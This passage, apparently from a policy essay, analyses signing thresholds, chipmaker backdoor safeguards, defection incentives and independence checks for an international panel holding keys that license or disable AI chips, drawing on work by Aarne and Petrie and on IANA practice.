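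Permitting chips to run and disabling them are different decisions that may need different thresholds. With Petrie's licences, one threshold governs both, so raising it to prevent misuse also makes a shutdown easier.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design that separates these decisions more clearly. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and enforces rules written in its firmware. It stops the chip if nobody installs an update within a set period, such as three months.

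In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that every major state or bloc should have to approve new rules, but that a smaller number, such as a majority, could extend existing ones, so that a dispute over new rules would not shut down every chip. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so disabling a country's chips would require all of those states to refuse.

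On the corrected three-group panel, different thresholds would work out as follows.

| Threshold | Causes needed to authorise | Causes needed to block | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 1 | 3 | Renewing licences for known chips |
| 5 of 9 | 2 | 2 | Licensing new chips |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 1 | Changing the rules |

Each use would need its own key, because a key has only one access rule. A low threshold for renewals protects countries from rivals switching off their chips. But it also allows a single group to keep smuggled chips running, so a higher threshold would suit a panel whose main purpose is enforcement.

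Aarne and Petrie also warn that a few states could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. They suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting updates, but leave the details to future research.

### Chipmakers and the states behind them

The three-group panel has an R of 2, but the whole system has an R of 1 if the chipmaker can bypass the panel with its own firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design. Requiring the panel to sign firmware as well would prevent this, but the chipmaker could still build a hidden flaw into the chip.

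Aarne and Petrie describe how two rival blocs could guard against a backdoor in an AI chip's security processor. Each bloc would build its own processor, and the chip would run only if the two processors gave matching outputs. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cost of the security hardware might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The part that compares the outputs would still need a protective enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

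States that make the chips may refuse to share control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield sees access to chips as the main incentive for countries to join an agreement, which gives the countries that control the supply a strong position in negotiations over seats on the panel.

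Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on a veto, because without one the others could write rules against the kind of chip or model it relies on. Smaller states could share one vote as a group. A workable compromise might be to give the United States and China vetoes over new rules but not renewals.

They also model whether two rivals would stay in an agreement. Let W be the value of winning an AI race compared with cooperating, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Breaking it pays only if

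W × (1 − d) × p > 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, p has to exceed 74%. This is encouraging for evenly matched rivals who can detect cheating quickly, but less so for a panel today, because a country that controls most of the chip supply might think its chance of winning is higher. The first panel will therefore probably look more like the allied-led one than the three-group one.

### Keeping a panel independent

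Holders' ties will change after they join the panel. A panel could copy Chrome's requirement that operators report any loss of independence as soon as possible, and extend it to cover new contractors, suppliers and delegated permissions. Self-reporting alone is weak, so inspectors should check the reports. IANA requires the people with recovery shares to prove once a year that they still have them. A panel could combine a similar check with a review of who can log in to each holder's equipment.

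The panel should also replace suppliers in stages. IANA kept its old and new HSMs side by side during the key change, which let it test the new ones before depending on them. A 5-of-9 panel could also stay within the limit of four holders per maker throughout the replacement.

When a member leaves, the remaining holders should create fresh shares, as the League of Entropy does when its membership changes. Former members' old shares would still work if combined, so the panel should also start a new key for each generation of chips instead of relying on one for decades.

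Replacing many holders at once would lose experience and create an opening for an attacker. IANA can retire crypto officers after five years of service, but it replaces at most one per ceremony for this reason. It sets no term limit for the people with recovery shares, and three of the seven have served since 2010.

A panel can also become less independent without anyone joining or leaving. In early 2024, two of the seven officers at the root key's eastern site lived in NATO countries, and another lived in Sweden. When Sweden joined NATO that March, the number living in NATO countries rose to three, the signing threshold.

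On the three-group panel, a similar decision by Switzerland would give the American allies four seats. R would still be 2, but if the allies were all compromised together, an attacker would need only one more holder instead of two. Under the middle assumptions, the attacker's chance of getting the missing signatures by corrupting other holders separately would rise from 1.2% to 14%. The panel should therefore recalculate its scores after any such change, and always before a manufacturer builds the public key into a new generation of chips.
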